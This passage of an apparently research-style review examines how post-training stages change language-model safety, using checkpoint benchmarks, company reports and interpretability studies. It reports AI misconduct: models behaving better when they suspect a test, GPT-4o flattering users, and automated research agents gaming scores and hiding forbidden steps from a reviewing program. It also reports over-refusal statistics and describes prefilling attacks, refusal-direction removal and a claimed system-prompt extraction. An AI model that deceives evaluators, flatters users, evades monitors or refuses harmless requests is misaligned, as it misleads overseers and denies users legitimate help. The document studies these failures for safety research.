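This is about a thirtyfold reduction in both models, far larger than normal variation between training runs could explain. On prompts modelled on real ChatGPT use, the rate of deception only roughly halved.

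The trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, so the researchers checked whether they had become honest or just better at spotting tests. They first looked at whether covert actions were rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test. Such a correlation might only mean that the easiest scenarios were also the most obvious tests, so they also edited the reasoning to make a model more or less convinced that it was being tested, then let it continue. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test, and more when they did not.

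Evaluation awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour. Schoen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it accounts for part of the reduction. o3 would have to recognise the test and behave well in at least 97 per cent of test cases for evaluation awareness to explain the whole drop from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent, assuming it was as deceptive as before whenever it didn't recognise a test. That seems unlikely but is possible, because o3 could recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, and altering the written reasoning would not remove that awareness.

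## Measurements of released checkpoints and reports from production training

Training o3 and o4-mini against covert actions required OpenAI's own models and methods. Outside researchers can't run such an experiment, but they can test the models that developers release. A few developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, and anyone can give each checkpoint the same harmful requests. The test requires a few thousand answers per model and no training. The models also come from a real development process.

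### What the difference between two checkpoints measures

Suppose a developer releases a model after SFT and again after DPO, and the share of unsafe answers rises from 3 to 5 per cent. The developer trained the second model from the first, so apart from chance the 2-point rise is the effect of the DPO stage. But that stage combined a new loss, new prompts, new responses and more training. The comparison shows what happened when this developer ran this stage once, which may differ from what DPO does in general.

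The order of the stages also affects the result. A stage that starts from an unsafe rate of 3 per cent can lower it by at most 3 percentage points but could raise it by up to 97, so the same data and method might look helpful at the start of post-training and harmful at the end.

Comparisons between two branches, or between two companies' models, are even weaker evidence of an intervention's effect. A chat model and a reasoning model may share a base model, but they differ in all the training that followed.

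### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. Seven are the base model and the three stages of each main branch: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons in writing first. Each model answered 436 SORRY-Bench requests and 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each final answer safe or unsafe. The last column uses SORRY-Bench's own judge, which labels whether an answer fulfils the request. All figures are percentages.

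| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |

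In both branches, the largest change came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Its exact size means little, because the base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the later models received it in a chat format.

DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and with both judges. In the Instruct branch, the rise on SORRY-Bench was only 10 more unsafe answers out of 436, which the choice of prompts could explain. The rise of 4.1 points on AILuminate is about four standard errors, so it would probably appear with a different set of prompts too. Reinforcement learning reversed some or all of the rise, except in the Instruct branch on AILuminate, where the rate rose another point.

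The preference data may explain this, because the preferred response in the Think pairs always came from the larger model, whether or not that model refused. Tülu 3's refusals of harmful requests also fell slightly at the DPO stage, and general preference data sharply reduced refusals in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. These results do not show that the DPO loss itself makes models less safe.

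The finished Think model gave more unsafe answers than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues warn against concluding that training a model to reason makes it less safe, because the branches also differ in their data and training objectives. In the tests, Instruct models could write up to 1,024 tokens, while Think models could write up to 12,000. The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and another training run of either branch might give a different gap.

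A test on Qwen3 compares the model with and without written reasoning. Users can switch the reasoning on or off, so both conditions use the same weights and there is no difference in training.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase at 8 billion parameters is borderline (p = 0.05), but the other three are clear. Switching on reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 9 points without further training, and the gap between the two Olmo 3 branches falls within that range. Part of that gap may therefore come from reasoning before answering rather than from less safe weights.

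Missing answers can also distort safety comparisons between models. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced no final answer to 36 per cent of the AILuminate prompts. Of the answers it gave, 18.3 per cent were unsafe, compared with 15.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. If missing answers count as safe, VibeThinker's rate falls to 11.7 per cent and it appears safer than Qwen.

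### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The other five Olmo 3 checkpoints come closer to a controlled comparison. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO first, and trained each version on different tasks.

| Tasks in reinforcement learning | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
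| Following instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

The models share a starting point and a general method, and the spread of 45 points is far too large for ordinary variation between runs, so it must come mostly from the tasks and their rewards. Elcock and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths and code barely changed finished assistants. The choice of tasks matters much more here, perhaps because training started from a base model, which has no settled way of responding to a harmful request.

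If the language model that scores chat answers rates only helpfulness, it probably gives refusals low scores, which would likely explain the chat model's high rate. The low rate after training on instructions is harder to explain, because a model would count as safe whether it refused or followed the format of a request without giving useful content. Latif and colleagues did not test which happened, and they did not measure over-refusal in any of the twelve checkpoints.

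### Base and instruct models in several languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured both kinds of error in five model families, using prompts in many languages. The table compares each base model with the finished instruct model. The results columns show, in order, the percentage of multilingual attacks that succeeded, of continuations that were toxic, and of OR-Bench requests that were refused.

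| Model | Successful attacks | Toxic continuations | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 12.2 → 0.7 | 45.9 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 82.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.4 → 0.5 | 7.9 → 7.8 | 3.6 → 83.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.7 → 2.1 | 45.9 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 0.8 | 48.2 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 45.7 → 3.8 | 27.9 → 79.8 |

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models safer but also increases over-refusal. The pattern holds in most families, but Llama had the largest fall in successful attacks with almost no rise in refusals. In Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, instruction tuning increased refusals without a measured safety benefit, because the base model was already as safe as the instruct model on both tests.

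The base models rarely refuse harmless requests because they rarely refuse anything, so their low refusal rates are not an achievement. The instruct models' high rates overstate how often they refuse harmless requests, because the researchers' judge rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests as harmful, and a perfect model would refuse some of them. But this does not explain most of the 83 per cent of requests that the two Apertus models refused.

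Over-refusal also appeared at different stages in the two versions of Apertus. The first version already refused 81.7 per cent of the OR-Bench requests after SFT. Version 1.5 refused 3.6 per cent after SFT, and the rate rose later. A researcher who tested only one version might have concluded that SFT generally causes over-refusal, or that preference training does.

For Olmo 3, the conclusion depends on the test. This table shows the model's results from its SFT checkpoint to the finished instruct model. WildGuard here means test prompts built from the WildGuard dataset, including harmless versions of the harmful requests.

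| Measure | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuard prompts, other languages | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| Successful attacks, multilingual red-team prompts | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 10.1% | 52.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard prompts in English | 45.5% | 12.9% |

The later stages made Olmo 3 more vulnerable to one set of harmful prompts and less vulnerable to the other. Over-refusal rose fivefold on OR-Bench and fell by about 70 per cent on the other two tests. The harmless WildGuard prompts are a doubtful measure, because human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels in a sample from the same project. But both checkpoints received the same prompts, so wrong labels can't easily explain the 33-point fall in refusals. A study that reported only one benchmark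 for each kind of error could have reached any of four conclusions about these stages, depending on which benchmarks it used.

In a controlled comparison, the same researchers further trained three Apertus checkpoints (base, SFT and finished). They gave each the same SFT on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests and general data, followed by DPO on pairs drawn from the new model's own answers. Attacks in other languages on their version of HarmBench then succeeded 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4 per cent of the time, so the developer's earlier training made no lasting difference on this measure. It did affect over-refusal, since the new model refused 23.7 per cent of OR-Bench requests when training began from the base model and about 35 per cent when it began from either of the others.

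In this training, DPO usually lowered the attack success rate. After the new SFT, it cut the finished Olmo 3 model's rate from 4.3 to 2.9 per cent on HarmBench and from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent on WildGuard prompts. The preference pairs for harmful requests favoured refusal, unlike many of the pairs in Olmo 3's own DPO stage. That earlier stage had the opposite effect, which fits the view that its preference pairs, not the DPO loss, made Olmo 3 less safe.

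### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Companies train at a much larger scale than any of the open experiments, and on data that outsiders lack, such as ratings from millions of users. Their reports can describe problems that appear only in full production training. But the companies rarely publish the training data or models needed for a controlled comparison, so outsiders usually can't check their explanations by retraining.

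OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company prepares such updates. Developers test many small post-training changes separately, combine the promising ones in a single model, and evaluate that model before launch. The withdrawn update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal.

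The combined changes could have increased flattery in two ways. They might interact, so that one makes the model flatter users only when another is present. Or each might add too little flattery to notice in a separate test, while the total might be large. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by training a model for every combination of the changes, which would take eight models for three changes. In its account, OpenAI reports no such comparison and calls its explanation an "early assessment".

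The tests of the combined model also missed the problem. Scores on the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

Those signals were a poor check on this change because the company judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had just added as a reward. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model. A useful test would have needed a separate measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is wrong.

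The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and pointed to differences that could have caused the behaviour. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem quickly, and began restoring the old model the next day. Without tests of the old and new weights under both prompts, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from training.

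OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not go into this detail. Willison quotes that statement in a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the statement, so even a brief training fault could affect a very large number of conversations. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat it as a reason to delay.

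### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic also published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to correct ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and build on it.

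The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and a perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks that measure the same fault. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent and the geometric mean is 40 per cent. A method that fails to improve the score on one of the benchmarks has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest.

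The researchers then checked the results in several ways.

| Check | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Detect methods that suit only the known tests | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults |
| Conversations of one to five turns run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | Test behaviour outside fixed benchmarks | Better than the untrained model in almost every case |
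| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Detect methods that suit only one small model | The improvement remained |
| Tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions | Detect loss of general ability | Ability largely preserved |
| Monitoring of 1,601 agent runs | Detect cheating | 2.4 per cent of runs excluded |

Some agents cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. Monitoring can only exclude the cheating it detects, so the hidden benchmark and Petri provide stronger protection. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

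The check on general ability is fairly lenient, because a method fails only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's. With 500 questions and about 60 per cent accuracy, for example, the trained model could score more than 8 points lower and still pass. None of the three ability tests includes harmless questions that look dangerous, so they would also fail to detect a moderate rise in over-refusal.

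The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who work on AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for every fault. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. But the people could not see a result and revise their proposal, while the agents could do so many times.

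The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but it could explain a smaller one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents.

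They have also narrowed the study's title, which was originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. This limit is sensible because the method depends on benchmarks that already measure the failure. Agents given the benchmarks that OpenAI used in April 2025, for example, would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

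Most of this work resembles outside researchers' small experiments more than production training, though two further tests came closer to production. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model, and both groups reduced all ten faults together. Both groups used Petri's scores as their target, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

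The other test used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the automated researcher, brought the checkpoint's scores on the ten faults close to the released model's. Published post-training pipelines for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples for alignment, but they also target many behaviours that these scores don't measure. The code and benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat the work on small open models, but not the test on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the checkpoint.

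## What measurements inside the model and theory add

A benchmark score shows what a model writes or chooses, and two models can reach the same score for different reasons. One may refuse harmful requests only because it strongly tends to open with "I can't", while another may keep reacting to signs of harm throughout its answer. Both look safe on a plain list of harmful requests, but an attacker who supplies the first words of the answer would get a harmful answer only from the first model.

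In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3 8B by different methods. On StrongREJECT requests, most of them disguised by jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time against one version and 3.8 per cent against the other. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the rates were 36.6 and 18.8 per cent. A measurement inside the model would be valuable if it let researchers predict the gap on WildJailbreak when they had run only StrongREJECT. Three papers from 2024 describe what researchers might look for inside the model.

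### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their own base models. Both models read the same harmful request $x$ and the same harmful answer $y$. At each position $t$, the researchers measured how much the two predictions for the next token differed, using the KL divergence:

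$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. As an invented example, suppose the safe model starts with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and the base model 5 per cent. Counting only "refuse" and "comply" as options, $D_1$ is 2.84. Suppose that after 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the safe model would turn to a refusal 5 per cent of the time and the base model 3 per cent. The divergence is then 0.006. Qi, Panda and colleagues likewise found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment, and it explains why prefilling attacks work. Their remedy was to train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

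Later work shows that the pattern depends on the training. *FalseReject* (2025) describes SFT with structured reasoning about harmless requests that look dangerous. The trained models' difference from the base model stayed high beyond the first five tokens, well above that of the official instruct models. But the test text consisted of refusals, so a large difference late in the answer may reflect only a distinctive way of phrasing them, and it doesn't show that the model would recover from a harmful opening. The DPO experiment by Kumar and colleagues is better evidence, because the training lowered the probability of unsafe tokens well into the answer and made Qwen harder to attack by prefilling.

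Training a model to refuse even late in an answer can also make it refuse more harmless questions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports refusal rates for nine models on XSTest's harmless questions, with part of the answer already written. Deep Alignment, a defence trained this way, refused substantially more of these questions than the paper's own method, and its refusal rate depended more on how much of the answer was already written.

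### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $S$, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x), \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

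Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $\hat r$ is the direction $r$ scaled to length 1. The second formula removes the part of an activation that lies along that direction. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Removing the direction made chat models answer harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Because changing the activations changed the models' behaviour, these results are evidence of causation, not only correlation.

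Later studies, several of which Nguyen and colleagues review, have confirmed that refusal is concentrated but cast doubt on whether it lies in a single direction. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) bypassed safety training by changing one neuron. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that together form a cone, with the difference in averages as its axis. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after an edit has stopped it from refusing.

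### Toxic features that DPO leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO in GPT-2 medium, a small, old model. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxicity in the activations and used it to find neurons that push the output towards toxic words. DPO made the model's text much less toxic but hardly changed the effect those neurons have when they fire. Instead, it shifted the activations that reach them, so they fired less. When they made a few of the neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity came back.

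Yang, Sondej and colleagues later repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. The toxic features do seem to survive DPO, but switching off the toxic neurons accounted for at most about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. Small shifts across very many other neurons produced the rest.

A model that keeps such features needs only a small change to use them again, which helps explain why safety training is often easier to undo than the data filtering of O'Brien and colleagues.

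### Three training methods seen from inside

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method changes how a model computes a refusal. They started from three base models and trained them with plain SFT, SFT with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO. ORPO is related to DPO but needs no reference model. It trains on the preferred response while raising that response's odds relative to the rejected one. The table's figures are all percentages.

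| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
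| ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO resisted attacks best, but its training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them ordinary requests. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used 11,179 prompts, which seem to come entirely from a safety dataset. The paper nonetheless describes the data as matched.

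In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. To find which parts of a model cause refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations in one part of the model with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the output moved from refusing towards complying. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect evenly over many parts. In Llama after SFT, the effect centred on one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

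Nguyen and colleagues propose three criteria for safe training: refusal should not depend on a few components, pushing the model towards safety should not reduce its ability, and small, local edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour. They conclude that none of the methods met all three. This fairly describes the nine trained models, but it doesn't establish a trade-off. The criteria have no numerical thresholds. Their objection to reasoning is that it needs extra computation, which is not one of the criteria. They also say that ORPO fails to separate safety from ability because the trained model refuses too many harmless requests, yet Gemma's knowledge score after ORPO stayed between 45 and 47 per cent while they steered the model.

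The researchers link the weakness of SFT against role-play attacks to its reliance on attention heads. This explanation came after the attack results, so it does not show that the internal measurements predicted failure. It might fit Llama, but in Gemma, SFT and ORPO had the same even structure, and StrongREJECT attacks still succeeded 31 per cent of the time after SFT and never after ORPO. Each model also had a single training run, and when the researchers ran one finished checkpoint twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

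### Editing the Safety Pretraining checkpoints

If refusal depends on one direction, spreading safety through pretraining might make refusal harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on models released by Maini and colleagues. Abliteration means deleting the refusal direction while the model runs. They gave the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to ten models before and after the edit.

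The edit removed many refusals from the model trained only on safe and rewritten pages. Models also trained with warning labels or refusal dialogues lost fewer, and the model trained with the full recipe changed least of the safety-pretrained models. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout.

A test with only 50 prompts can reveal a collapse, but it can't rank the recipes, because the 95 per cent margin on a refusal rate can reach 14 points in either direction and each recipe had only one trained model. The judge, GPT-5, agreed closely with people, but that comparison covered answers to only ten of the prompts.

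The edit may not have removed what produces refusals. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted the average of the harmful prompts from the harmful activations and the average of the harmless prompts from the harmless ones, then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. This removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used to find refusal. Qwen3 lost no refusals, which could mean that it is robust or that the edit deleted something irrelevant. The result is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Minder and colleagues, in which removing the refusal direction did the most damage to the models with reflections. Safety data in pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee protection from such edits.

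### Elasticity: a pull towards the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for why safety training is fragile. They start from the fact that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress that text, because a token to which the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits. They treat all of a model's training as compressing several datasets with one shared code, and assume that a model of limited size can capture only the first part of each response.

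Let $D_1$ be a large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ a much smaller alignment dataset and $D_3$ a tiny amount of further fine-tuning. In their theorem, adding $D_3$ worsens the compression of both earlier datasets, by amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ that are inversely proportional to their sizes:

$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx c\,\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The constant $c$ is unknown. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and call the effect elasticity.

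Olmo 3 was trained on about 132 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If $c$ is 1, fine-tuning that raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token would raise its loss on post-training text by 0.13 bits per token. On average, the probability of a pretraining token would fall by less than 0.1 per cent, and that of a post-training token by about 9 per cent.

The theorem gets this unequal ratio from an added assumption about how probability is spread within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. Shared compression alone does not produce the ratio. If one dataset has 1,000 copies of the answer A, another has 100 copies of B, and 10 copies of C are added, the shares of A and B both shrink by the factor 1,100/1,110, so each answer takes the same extra 0.013 bits to encode. The theorem also treats the datasets as one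 pool, so it does not account for the order of training.

In one of two kinds of experiment, they tested for resistance by saving three checkpoints during SFT and training each on answers written by the others. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. For example, one pair of losses for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca was 0.159 and 0.202. However, the earlier checkpoints may simply write more predictable text. Scoring both sets of answers with an unrelated model would check this.

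In a test for rebound, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. A higher starting point alone wouldn't explain why the models with more safe training ended up less safe. But unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the decline may not be a return to pretraining behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral data would be a better test of whether models return to it.

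Some independent evidence is consistent with elasticity. In the final-window experiment by Lu and colleagues, the same amount of safety text protected refusals less as the preceding pretraining grew longer.

### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the effects of training through the characters that a model can imitate. Like Minder and colleagues, they hold that post-training draws on characters learned in pretraining. They call the resulting character the Assistant, and they claim no originality for the idea. To predict what a training example will do, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as an update of probabilities:

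$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{persona})$$

Suppose a model gives 99 per cent probability to an honest persona and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The honest persona adds a security flaw unasked in 1 per cent of its answers, and the malicious persona does so in 50 per cent. One flawed answer raises the probability of the malicious persona to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code, both personas would supply it equally often, so the probabilities would not change. With these invented numbers, the formula reproduces both emergent misalignment and the protection from inoculation prompting.

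The account also predicts that facts about the Assistant can change its behaviour without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. Another, easily tested prediction is that an assistant trained to say it doesn't know its system prompt should become more willing to lie elsewhere than one trained to say it can't reveal the prompt.

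Evidence from inside models gives the account some support. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detect emotion equally well in the activations of base and instruction-tuned models. This shows only that the encoding existed before post-training, which other accounts also allow. In a more direct test, *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters transferred some of their traits to the Assistant, although the stories contained no evidence about the Assistant itself.

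Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model was close to even over 50 versions of the test. So post-training changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. We wouldn't expect this if post-training simply refined the Assistant character.

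### Results that fit neither theory well

The results of the Charter and Coin experiment are hard to explain by elasticity. Elasticity can explain why Baines and colleagues overrode the Charter documents so easily, since even 190 million tokens are few compared with all of pretraining. But a model drifting back towards its pretraining should have moved towards the control, which chose the Charter 37 per cent of the time, and the model instead fell below that, to 13 per cent. Clear examples also moved the control about equally far in both directions, with no sign of a pull towards one side.

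Persona selection explains the reversal more easily, because only the clear examples are evidence about the clerk's motives. But a persona is supposed to have consistent values, and the fine-tuned model's stated preference was still for rules over profit. A defender of persona selection could answer that training had selected a hypocritical persona, but an account that allows any such persona once the results are known predicts very little.

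Other results also fit the persona account poorly. Demonstrating five of the Charter's clauses only partly improved compliance with the other two, although under the persona account it should have selected a clerk who follows the whole Charter. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not show emergent misalignment consistently. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues as evidence that training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes the finished assistant worse. It did when the documents came late in training, but the model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the model trained without them.

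Neither theory yet gives developers a number they can check in advance, such as how many contradictory examples a model can be trained on before its behaviour changes. A fair test would take models that score equally well at the start, record the theory's prediction of which will fail first, and then train them to see whether the prediction is correct.
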